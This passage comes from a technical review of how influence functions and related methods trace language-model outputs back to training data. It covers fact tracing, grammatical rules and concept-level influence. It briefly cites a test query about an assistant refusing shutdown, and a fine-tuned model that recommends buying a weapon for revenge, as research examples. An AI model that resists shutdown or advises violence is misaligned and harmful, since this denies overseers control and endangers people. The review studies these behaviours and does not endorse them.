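| Joke biography of Justin Bieber as prime minister, mentioning the band Nickelback | News of a Nickelback award nomination (2.570) | Satire about Brexit (0.096) |
| Naming the Consumer Price Index as a measure of inflation | Text stating this fact (0.122) | Text stating this fact (0.055) |

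The models differ little on the simple fact in the last row. In the other rows, the larger model's text is closer to the query in subject or method. The larger model's scores are also lower in every row, which would make sense if it draws on more texts, although these are selected examples.

Grosse and colleagues filtered the texts they displayed, which could make the lists look more meaningful than they are. They noticed that a text often seemed irrelevant when nearly all its influence came from a few tokens. To screen out such texts, they took the square root of the sum of the squared token scores and divided it by the sum of their absolute values. The result is 1 if all the influence comes from one token, 0.71 if two tokens contribute equally and 0.58 if three do. They normally left out texts above 0.67.

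Those texts are also the most likely to be cases of surface matching, and Grosse and colleagues don't know whether they reflect errors in the method or real influence. The same filter was used for both model sizes, so the filter probably doesn't explain the contrast between them.

Crowdworkers were also asked to describe how the most influential texts for seven queries related to those queries, and they found most of the texts relevant. However, they saw no random texts for comparison, and people who are asked to find a connection may well find one.

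### Translated queries and reversed sentences

Translated queries give better evidence of shared meaning. Grosse and colleagues found the ten English texts that most influenced each of two English queries, one about an assistant refusing to be shut down and one about what water is made of. They then measured the same texts' influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the queries. In the smallest model, the texts had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size.

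An English text shares almost no words with a Korean query, so shared vocabulary can't explain this result. The result covers only two queries, but no one had to judge whether the texts looked relevant.

Grosse and colleagues also varied word order. They invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and wrote synthetic training sentences about it. The query described the office, and the model had to complete it with the name. A reworded training sentence kept its influence as long as it had the same meaning and put the name last.

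When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence fell sharply. Deleting the description of the office from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

Order also mattered in translation. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, one text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence score of 0.116. Putting the Mandarin first reduced the score to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

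A reversed sentence means the same thing to a reader, so its low influence score is evidence against the idea that influence tracks meaning as people understand it. The score is equally strong evidence against simple word matching, because the reversed sentence contains the same words, and a search based on shared words would give both versions the same score.

Training on the reversed sentence gives the model no practice at producing the name after the description. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a transformer uses its lower layers to interpret the words it has already read and its upper layers to form predictions. If so, training on the reversed sentence would change how the model reads "Zorald Pfaff" without changing how it predicts the name. They caution that influence functions describe only small changes around the final model, so full training might still connect the two directions.

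### Two readings of the same study

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites the study as showing that larger models rely on texts more abstractly related to the answer. The comparison of model sizes and the translated queries support this reading.

The paper also contains evidence that suggests influence depends heavily on shared wording. The smallest model's influential texts often share little more than a phrase with the query. When the query is a famous quotation, the influential texts contain its wording at every model size. Reversing a sentence also removes most of its influence.

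Even for the largest model, the most influential texts can share either the query's wording or its meaning, depending on which layers the calculation includes. When Grosse and colleagues used only the upper or only the lower third of the layers for the inflation query, the most influential text contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index". With only the middle third, it discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and other economic indicators without mentioning the index. Influence on memorised quotations was concentrated in the upper layers, and influence on mathematics and programming in the middle layers.

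So influential texts do become more abstractly related to a model's output as models grow, but large models still match words too. It is unclear how often each kind of match occurs, because most of the evidence consists of individual texts that researchers chose to show.

### Procedures and answers

Ruis and colleagues made a more systematic comparison, using two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both. The answers to these questions included the working.

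If a model learns a general procedure, the same documents should help with every problem that uses it. For each pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues therefore correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents. Many pairs that required the same kind of mathematics had a positive correlation, while most pairs of factual questions did not. The correlations were strongest for questions about slopes in the larger model.

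Documents with large gradients are unlikely to explain this pattern, because they would tend to rank highly for the factual questions too. A shared format is a more plausible explanation, since solutions to the same kind of problem are worded similarly. Ruis and colleagues tested this with control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. But if the answers to the control questions also lacked worked steps, the test could not distinguish a shared procedure from a shared way of setting out the steps. Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to the procedure and some to the formatting of the steps.

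They also searched each question's 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01 per cent, for the answer. They used keywords and a larger language model to find possible matches, then checked them by hand. For the mathematical questions, they also counted an answer as found if separate documents together contained all its steps.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
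|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Some of the factual answers appeared in Spanish or Portuguese documents, which again suggests that the influential texts share more than wording. Ruis and colleagues expected a lower rate for the larger model because its factual questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

The low rates for mathematics are informative only if the sampled documents contained the answers. A further search found solution steps in documents outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For slopes and linear equations, it found only three such steps in total, so the sample may not have contained those answers.

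The documents that ranked highly for slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope. Such a document appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. Answers to mathematical questions also depended less on any single document, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

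This is good evidence that the models learned methods from examples with different numbers, but weaker evidence that the scores don't depend on wording, because a text search for "slope" could find the same documents. Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pretraining data. They acknowledge that the models might instead rely on rare documents outside it, but think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant.

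### Finding the texts that state a fact

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) defined fact tracing as finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on Wikipedia sentences with a name hidden. They then tested tracing methods on facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, every method ranked a few hundred sentences, including all those labelled as stating the fact.

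One study compared a version of TracIn, a gradient method, with similarity between the model's activations and with BM25, which doesn't use the model. It measured success by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence. This is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if one always comes second. BM25 scored 0.78, activation similarity 0.64 and TracIn 0.62.

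Word search has an advantage here because a question about a person and a sentence about them usually both contain the person's name. The gradient method is also at a disadvantage because mT5 had already seen Wikipedia in pretraining. Sentences that the model already predicts well have small gradients, a problem that Akyürek and colleagues call saturation.

To remove both effects, they invented facts about entities with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". TracIn then scored 1.00 and BM25 0.88. Of the top ten sentences retrieved for each query, 99.5 per cent of TracIn's stated the fact, compared with 52 per cent of BM25's. *FASTTRACK* (2024) found that paraphrasing the queries in the original Wikipedia test sharply reduced BM25's accuracy. BM25 can also return a sentence that contradicts the fact, because it only matches words.

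In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, using TrackStar to score all 365 million passages in the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model. For 5,415 facts, BM25 again found supporting texts much more often than TrackStar did. TrackStar's results moved closer to the texts that state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, but BM25 was still better at finding them.

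### Changing a prediction without stating the fact

A text that states a fact may not be the one that most affects whether the model recalls it. Chang and colleagues tested this by training the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved text and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten texts for each fact. The table gives the results for 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and for the full pretraining data. Gecko, in the table, is an embedding model.

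| Texts chosen by | Wikipedia: facts with a supporting text in the top ten | Wikipedia: change in probability | Pretraining data: facts with a supporting text in the top ten | Pretraining data: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (sentences that state the fact) | all | +0.52% | not tested | not tested |
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31% | 82.6% | +0.54% |
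| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% | 51.5% | +2.11% |

On both collections, TrackStar found fewer supporting texts than BM25, but the texts it found raised the probability of the right answer more than twice as much. The sentences it found in Wikipedia even had more effect than sentences that state the fact.

The retrieved texts may have influenced the model for several reasons. For the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top text was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, it was a biography of a professor also named Alemayehu. Such a text might help the model guess from an association between names and places. Other texts contain the answer, which may make the model more likely to give that answer to any question. About 62 per cent of the retrieved texts contained at least part of the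 answer's name. Some retrieved texts were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for the statement that Cadillac originated in Detroit.

The one-step test favours gradient methods, because a gradient score estimates the effect of such a step. This doesn't guarantee a strong result, since a plain gradient dot product raised the probability by only 0.04 per cent on the pretraining data. More importantly, the test measures how texts would change the finished model, which may have learned the fact from other texts.

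Retraining gives more direct evidence about the source of a model's answers. *TRAK* (2023) introduces a method that compares compressed gradients after correcting them for curvature, and tests it on Akyürek and colleagues' Wikipedia data. The researchers took facts that a small version of mT5 answered correctly after fine-tuning, then removed selected texts and trained again. Accuracy fell by 34 per cent without the texts TRAK ranked highest, 10 per cent without those BM25 chose, and 12 per cent without those labelled as stating the facts.

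This supports the claim that other texts can matter more than those that state a fact. But mT5 had already been exposed to Wikipedia, so fine-tuning may have mainly taught it how to answer this kind of question, using facts it had partly learned before. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of what makes the model produce a fact than of where the fact first came from.

Part of the gap may also come from how the scores treat words that the model already predicts well. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare the usual loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct token:

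gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

Suppose a document contains the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and the model already gives "Warsaw" a probability of 99 per cent. In the document's loss gradient, the log-odds gradient for "Warsaw" is then scaled down to a hundredth of its size, while those for less predictable words keep most of their size.

When Yu and colleagues used the negative log-odds instead, EK-FAC, TRAK and the gradient dot product all predicted the effects of retraining on the Wikipedia data up to 4.9 times better. A text that states a fact can therefore have a low influence score because of saturation, even if it helped the model learn that fact.

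### Facts and style in small models

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, studied style as well as facts. They trained one small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on books from Project Gutenberg, then generated text from each. Their method trains one copy of the model to make the generated text more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks the training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

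They tested each method by training the original model for one step on the passages that method ranked highest, then measuring the size of the relative change in the generated text's probability, whether it rose or fell. The table gives the average change for the top passage and for the top 20 together.

| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
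| Random passages | 1.6% | 8.9% | 42.9% | 42.8% |
| BM25 | 159.1% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 104.4% |
| Gecko | 43.5% | 14.5% | 127.5% | 258.5% |
| TrackStar | 3.9% | 10.3% | 61.7% | 60.6% |
| Reverse method | 133.8% | 76.7% | 98.3% | 470.7% |

On Wikipedia, the passages with the most words in common had large effects, while the passages TrackStar chose had little more effect than random ones. Chang and colleagues found the opposite with their 8-billion-parameter model, so gradient scores don't outperform word search for every model and test. The comparison isn't exact, because this version of TrackStar left out the curvature correction for the type of query, and the measure also gives high scores to passages that make the generated text less likely.

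Word search did worse on the books than both Gecko and the reverse method. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to style, which they expect to come from many passages rather than one. For four generated sentences, they also removed up to 100 passages and retrained the book model. The loss rose most when they removed the passages selected with the reverse method.

However, passages by the same author often share characters, settings and subjects as well as style. The experiment didn't vary these separately, so it can't show which of them made the passages influential.

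## Do the retrieved examples really carry the property being explained?

Many retrieved examples do carry the property, but the share depends on which property is being explained. In experiments on small language models, researchers removed the sentences that show a grammatical rule, retrained the model without them, and kept the test questions it then got wrong. The removed sentences made up 30 to 86 per cent of the best influence method's top ten results, depending on the rule. For facts, the share was at most 35 per cent. Some of the other high-ranking sentences are probably errors, but retraining shows that many affect what a model learns.

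### Removing the property and retraining

A person who reads the ten most influential texts for a query can't tell how many relevant texts the method missed, or whether any of those it found were necessary for the model's prediction. They also have to guess which shared property explains the ranking. For instance, "The boy hurt himself" and "The man blamed himself" follow the same grammatical rule, contain the word "himself" and have a male subject.

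A controlled data split replaces much of this guesswork with a test:

1. Choose a property and write a filter that divides the training data into examples with the property and examples without it.
2. Train one model on all the data and another only on the examples without the property.
3. Keep the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. The removed examples are then the likely source of the right answers.
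4. Rank the training data by influence on these queries, and count how many top-ranked examples have the property.

Earlier fact-tracing tests counted a text as a correct result if it stated the fact, but the model might have learned the fact elsewhere. Training a second model can check this. For larger models, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, propose a form of retraining that needs less computation. They return to a saved copy of a partly trained model, alter the relevant documents in the next batch of data and repeat only that part of the training.

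### Four grammatical rules and a set of facts

Sindlinger and colleagues applied the full design to GPT-2-style models with up to 356 million parameters, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of English text. They chose four grammatical phenomena that they expected a model to learn from specific kinds of sentence. They tested each one with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow the rule. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows the results for the largest training set.

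| Phenomenon | Correct / incorrect sentence | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Pairs only the full model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 |
| Word order in questions (wh-islands) | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 |
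| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 |

Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negation or something similar nearby. Filtering reduced accuracy to about chance or below for every phenomenon except "there" sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the filter missed some of these sentences, and the rule for them also seems easy to learn. The question rule is also a weak test, because even the full model was right only 58.7 per cent of the time.

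For facts, they asked models to complete statements such as "The capital of Poland is" by ranking an average of about 32 possible answers. They counted a fact as known only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. They used the largest of these models and another trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and considered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each fact that the full model knew, they removed every sentence that named both entities, as well as sentences that named just one, unless that entity appeared in at least 30,000 sentences.

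Even this reduced accuracy only slightly, from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent for the Wikipedia model and from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent for the other. Nadkarni and colleagues also found that sentences naming both entities don't fully explain how models learn facts. A sentence can mention Paris and France without stating that Paris is the capital, and a model may guess the answer from other information.

The small drop also makes the remaining queries less reliable. The full Wikipedia model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, but the filtered model got 158 right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these 158 gains to less competition between answers. For example, a model trained on less text about Warsaw may be more likely to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models also received their training data in different orders, which can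 change answers by itself. The filtered model may therefore have gotten some of the 261 facts wrong for reasons unrelated to the sentences that supported them.

### The influence contrast

A sentence about a boy might make both "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" more probable without teaching the model which is correct. To isolate the difference, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence z by its influence contrast:

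contrast of z = (influence of z on the correct sentence) − (influence of z on the incorrect sentence)

Suppose "The boy hurt the dog" scores 0.40 for the correct sentence and 0.39 for the incorrect one, while "The man blamed himself" scores 0.20 and −0.05. The first ranks higher if only the score for the correct sentence counts, but its two scores differ by only 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the second.

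An influence score is linear in the query's gradient, so subtracting two queries' scores is the same as scoring with the difference between their gradients. The contrast therefore estimates a training example's effect on the gap between the two log-probabilities, which is what the accuracy test measures. This holds exactly for ordinary scores but only approximately here, because Sindlinger and colleagues divided each gradient by its length.

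*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) traces mistakes in generated text by comparing each mistake with a corrected version. The comparison matters because many changes to a model that make the correct output more probable don't make the mistake less probable.

### How many of the top ten had the property

Precision at 10 is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that have the property, averaged over queries. The table gives this figure for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, using the influence contrast on a sample of 5 million sentences.

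| Phenomenon | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, came last on three of them and on facts. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, but reached only 35 per cent for the model trained on mixed text and 26 per cent for the Wikipedia model.

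These figures for facts are still far better than chance. For the model trained on mixed text, the filter removed an average of about 8,000 sentences per known fact, so a random choice from 5 million would pick one of them well under 1 per cent of the time. But the task is easier on this sample than on the whole corpus, because the sample includes all the removed sentences for each fact and only about one in 29 of the others. The grammatical samples kept the original proportions.

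Some of the grammatical figures also depend on how the model's preference is scored. Total log-probability favours shorter sentences, and the tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps the other reflexives as one. When Sindlinger and colleagues corrected for length, the number of reflexive queries fell from 354 to 222 and K-FAC's precision rose to 46.2 per cent. For negative polarity items, only 8 of the 33 queries remained, and precision fell to 27.5 per cent. K-FAC remained the best method in both cases.

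BM25, which doesn't use the model, found the reflexive sentences with 100 per cent precision. This result was almost automatic, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun. Subtracting their BM25 scores therefore leaves a search for "himself", and the filter used the same words to identify reflexive sentences. BM25 matched K-FAC on word order in questions and did worse on the rest. For a factual pair such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the subtraction removes "Paris" and leaves a search for "France". BM25 did much better on facts when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

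Influence functions gave similar results for "there" sentences, questions and facts whether they ranked training examples by the correct sentence alone or by comparing it with an incorrect version. For reflexives and negative polarity items, using the correct sentence alone found far fewer training sentences of the right kind. This matters because someone explaining a model's answer usually has no incorrect version to compare it with, and may have to write one.

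Retrieving sentences with the property also doesn't show that the model connects them by the general rule. Among the reflexive sentences that K-FAC retrieved, 96.3 per cent contained the same pronoun as the query, such as "himself". The figure was 88.5 per cent for quantifiers after "there" and 79.0 per cent for negative polarity items. At least for reflexives, this is partly because the contrast between the two sentences emphasises the word that differs. Still, these results are compatible with a model that learns the behaviour of each word separately.

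### What the other sentences contained

Most of the remaining sentences in K-FAC's top ten for grammar contained part of the relevant pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help because "his" also has to agree with "boy". For negative polarity items, some sentences contained a negation or such an item, but not both. Models trained on more text had a much smaller share of reflexive sentences in the top ten and a larger share of related constructions.

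Sindlinger and colleagues examined the top ten sentences K-FAC retrieved for factual questions with the Wikipedia model. Only 19 per cent of the sentences named both entities in the fact, and 66 per cent named just one, such as Paris without France. About 22 per cent had no finite verb, and most of these also named a correct entity, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute the retrieval of these fragments to the normalisation, which gives one name a large share of the score in a very short text. A smaller number of sentences expressed the right kind of relation without the right pair of entities, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany for a question about France.

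The 66 per cent classed as misses may include some of the data whose removal made the model lose the fact. A sentence counted as correct in the precision figures only if it named both entities, but the filter had removed many sentences that named only one.

### Errors or indirect evidence?

*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) borrows a distinction from research on how children learn language. It describes direct evidence as sentences that show a form in use, and indirect evidence as sentences from which a learner has to infer what is grammatical. If a training sentence about "his knee" helps a model choose "himself", it is indirect evidence for the rule behind that choice.

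Models can learn from indirect evidence at least sometimes. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) reports that models learned the construction in "a beautiful five days" from related constructions, even when the training data contained no examples of it. But in the other 2024 experiment, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, models learned to use invented words inserted into the training data only from direct examples, not from indirect ones.

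When the model states a fact, a training sentence that names only France may just make "France" a more probable answer to any question about countries. Such a sentence is relevant to explaining why the model said "France", but not to finding the source of the fact.

Errors in the scores are also a plausible explanation. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding a property to the training data instead of removing one. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on documents about invented functions, each of which always returns the same value. The names and values were new to the model, so the documents about a function were the only possible source of its value. For a function with N documents, they measured the share of those documents that ranked in the top N.

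When each function had one document, TRAK found about 90 per cent of the documents and EK-FAC found 70 per cent. When each function had 50, TRAK found less than 10 per cent and EK-FAC found 45 per cent. When documents were added that copied the query's format but described irrelevant functions, TRAK's share fell to almost zero and EK-FAC's also fell. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

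Yu and colleagues traced the problem to saturation, in which the few tokens that state the value have small gradients and the rest of the document outweighs them. In one setting with 50 functions and the misleading documents included, the gradient dot product retrieved 1 per cent of the right documents. Using the negative log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 100 per cent.

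So a method can miss the true source even when no indirect evidence exists. The same problem may have lowered the figures for facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' study, though their sentences were short, averaging 24 tokens on Wikipedia, and had fewer irrelevant tokens to hide the important ones.

### Retraining without the indirect evidence

The most direct way to separate errors from indirect evidence is to remove the unexpected sentences and retrain. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical phenomena in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* They used a corpus of 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and five 67-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values.

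For each sentence pair, Dai and colleagues used the loss

log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = log-probability of the correct sentence − log-probability of the incorrect one

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss points in the same direction as the gradient of the influence contrast. Averaging the loss over many pairs gives more weight to harder pairs. A pair with m = 0 has a weight of 0.5, while a pair with m = 4 has a weight of 0.02.

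They ranked every training sentence with a normalised EK-FAC score, set aside those that matched a filter for the phenomenon, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. They then retrained each model from the same starting values, with the remaining sentences in the same order. For comparison, they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or sentences with high BM25 scores. They tested the models on different pairs from those used to compute influence.

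Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every phenomenon and every model. The extra drop, averaged over the five models, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across phenomena, with a median of about 12. The table shows average accuracy for six of the phenomena.

| Phenomenon | All data | Random sentences removed | BM25 sentences removed | Influential sentences removed |
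|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural verbs | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

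This is strong evidence that high-ranking sentences outside the filters are not just noise. Their effects were also specific, since removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

It is less clear that the removed sentences taught the models a grammatical rule. A model that had only lost a rule should score about 50 per cent, but without the influential sentences the models scored 6.3 per cent on the last phenomenon in the table, preferring the incorrect sentence almost every time. Selective removal could produce this result even if no rule was involved. Some training sentences push a model towards the correct member of a pair and others towards the incorrect one, so removing the first kind leaves the second with more effect. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for phenomena the models hadn't learned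 well, removal may only have shifted preferences about the sentence templates in the test.

The content of the removed sentences gives some support to a grammatical explanation. For 11 phenomena, Dai and colleagues could measure how many of the filter's structural conditions each sentence met, such as containing a clause that begins with "that". The influential sentences met these conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences, while their BM25 scores were only 15 to 33 per cent higher. Phenomena in the same grammatical category also shared more of their influential sentences, with an average overlap of 11.7 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent between categories.

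### How the filter defines a hit

Whether a sentence counts as indirect evidence depends on how narrowly the filter defines the property. For the test pair "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", Dai and colleagues list "It is not positioned to compete with those products" as indirect evidence. That sentence follows the same rule, that a demonstrative must agree in number with its noun, but the filter covered only nouns on a fixed list that didn't include "products".

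The results can depend heavily on what counts as a hit. Two studies tested reflexives with the same set of sentence pairs. Sindlinger and colleagues counted any sentence with a reflexive pronoun, and 30 per cent of K-FAC's top ten qualified. Dai and colleagues also required the subject to contain a relative clause, as in "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", and only 1.4 per cent of their top 100 qualified. The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" would be a hit in the first study and indirect evidence in the second. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and the studies also used different models and methods.

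Direct examples can also make up a low share of the retrieved sentences because the corpus has too few of them to fill a long list. In Dai and colleagues' study, direct examples made up at most 34.1 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon. The corpus contained only a few hundred direct examples of reflexives after a relative clause, which is less than 1 per cent of 60,000. For quantifiers after "there", direct examples made up 14.9 per cent of the top 60,000 but 90 per cent of the top 100, so the highest-ranked sentences for that phenomenon do mostly have the property, as Sindlinger and colleagues found.

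Filters also make mistakes. Sindlinger and colleagues checked two of theirs by hand on 100 candidate sentences for each phenomenon:

| Filter | Share of matched sentences that had the property | Share of sentences with the property that it matched |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 93% | 78% |
| Word order in questions | 62% | 62% |

More than a third of the apparent hits for questions may therefore be false, and more than a third of the real examples may have remained in the filtered training data. Dai and colleagues didn't check their influential sentences by hand, so some of those sentences may have been direct examples.

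Even a perfect filter can change more than the intended property. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that removing direct evidence had no consistent effect across phenomena and model types. Removing examples of how English forms questions even seemed to help the models learn the rule, possibly because these examples were complex sentences and the remaining data were simpler and easier to learn from.

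### Scale, random variation and properties without a source

All the models trained from scratch in these two studies are tiny by current standards, and Grosse and colleagues found that influential texts become more abstractly related to the query as models grow. A larger model might therefore rely more on indirect evidence, which would lower its precision without making the scores less accurate. The main obstacle to testing this is retraining. Even for a model with 67 million parameters, Dai and colleagues needed 270 retrained models and about 5,700 hours of processor time.

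Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed for each pair of models, so they couldn't measure how much precision varies between training runs. In their smallest models, trained on 68 million tokens, removing all the reflexive sentences appeared to raise accuracy on reflexives from 58.1 to 61.7 per cent. There were 276 pairs that only the full model got right and 312 that only the filtered model got right. Many of the 276 pairs that seemed to depend on the removed data may have changed only because of variation between training runs. Dai and colleagues' results are less open to this problem, because the team kept the starting values and the order of the data fixed and found the same direction of effect in all five models.

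The method also requires a property that a filter can isolate and that a model learns from particular examples. Sindlinger and colleagues chose their phenomena for this reason, and even then the facts largely survived filtering. Many properties that people want to explain are less suitable. A model might learn to write politely or to reason about cause and effect from small contributions across most of its training data. Removing all those examples would change the model in many other ways, and removing a few might change nothing, so there is no set of correct examples to score a ranking against.

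## Can influence be measured on a concept instead of a single query?

Researchers can measure influence on a concept by replacing the query's loss with a score for how strongly the network's activations match a labelled pattern, such as one for malice or flattery. In tests on two language models, this method found the training data behind such traits better than ordinary influence functions did. But the researcher chooses the pattern, so a list of relevant examples is weaker evidence of what the network encodes than it may appear.

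### Why one query is a poor stand-in for a trait

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model partly on extreme opinions, then asked it how it would get revenge on someone. The answer recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech.

An ordinary influence score measures a training example's effect on the probability of every word in an answer. When Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic for one query, the groups with the most influence included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When they measured influence on malice instead, the top groups included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This comparison is only an illustration, because the query was selected and the topics came from a different model's features.

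Averaging over many queries also dilutes irrelevant wording, but then someone has to collect answers that share the trait and little else.

### Directions that people have labelled

One can treat the activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe is a direction v in that space. Its dot product with an input's activations, a(x), gives the concept activation:

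f_v(x) = v · a(x)

*ConEx* (2026) finds such directions for image concepts by taking the average activations of images with the concept and subtracting the average for images without it. If flattering texts average (3, 1) and other texts average (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0), and a text with activations (4, 7) gets a concept activation of 8. Another way to find the direction is to train a linear classifier to separate the two groups.

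A sparse autoencoder learns its directions, called features, without concept labels, so someone has to name them afterwards. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) trained one with 32 features, then gave GPT-5 the 15 responses that activated each feature most and asked what those responses had in common. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checked descriptions of this kind by having a second language model use each one to predict which new texts would activate the feature.

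Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which probes recovered information from randomised representations, and others in which probes found features the model didn't use. Sparse autoencoders don't solve this problem, and according to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), their features don't consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks.

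### From a query's loss to a concept's activation

In the influence score g_q · H⁻¹ g_z, Kowal and colleagues replace g_q with c_q, the gradient of the concept activation on the query:

effect of extra weight on the concept activation ≈ −c_q · H⁻¹ g_z

With the minus sign, a positive value predicts that more training on z would make the activations match v more strongly. (Kowal and colleagues leave the sign out of their formula, which reverses the ranking.) The rest of the calculation stays the same, including the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature.

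The method still needs a query, because activations depend on the input. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's own answers to their test questions, usually averaging the gradients for the five answers that showed the trait most. Wording can therefore still affect the score, because it affects how the parameters shape the activations for those answers.

For one model, Kowal and colleagues used the activations at layer 20, which depend only on the parameters up to that layer. The score therefore also misses any effect of training on how later layers turn the concept into words.

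### What the cheaper versions leave out

The chain rule splits each gradient into two parts. Let J_q be the matrix of rates at which the query's activations change with each parameter, and J_z the same matrix for the training example. Let d_z be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the example's activations. Then c_q = J_qᵀ v and g_z = J_zᵀ d_z, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and the score becomes

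−v · (J_q H⁻¹ J_zᵀ) d_z

Kowal and colleagues simplify this in four steps:

1. Replace H with the identity matrix, giving −v · (J_q J_zᵀ) d_z. This drops the curvature.
2. Replace J_q J_zᵀ with the identity matrix, giving −v · d_z. This drops the query, and assumes that training changes every input's activations in the same way as the training example's.
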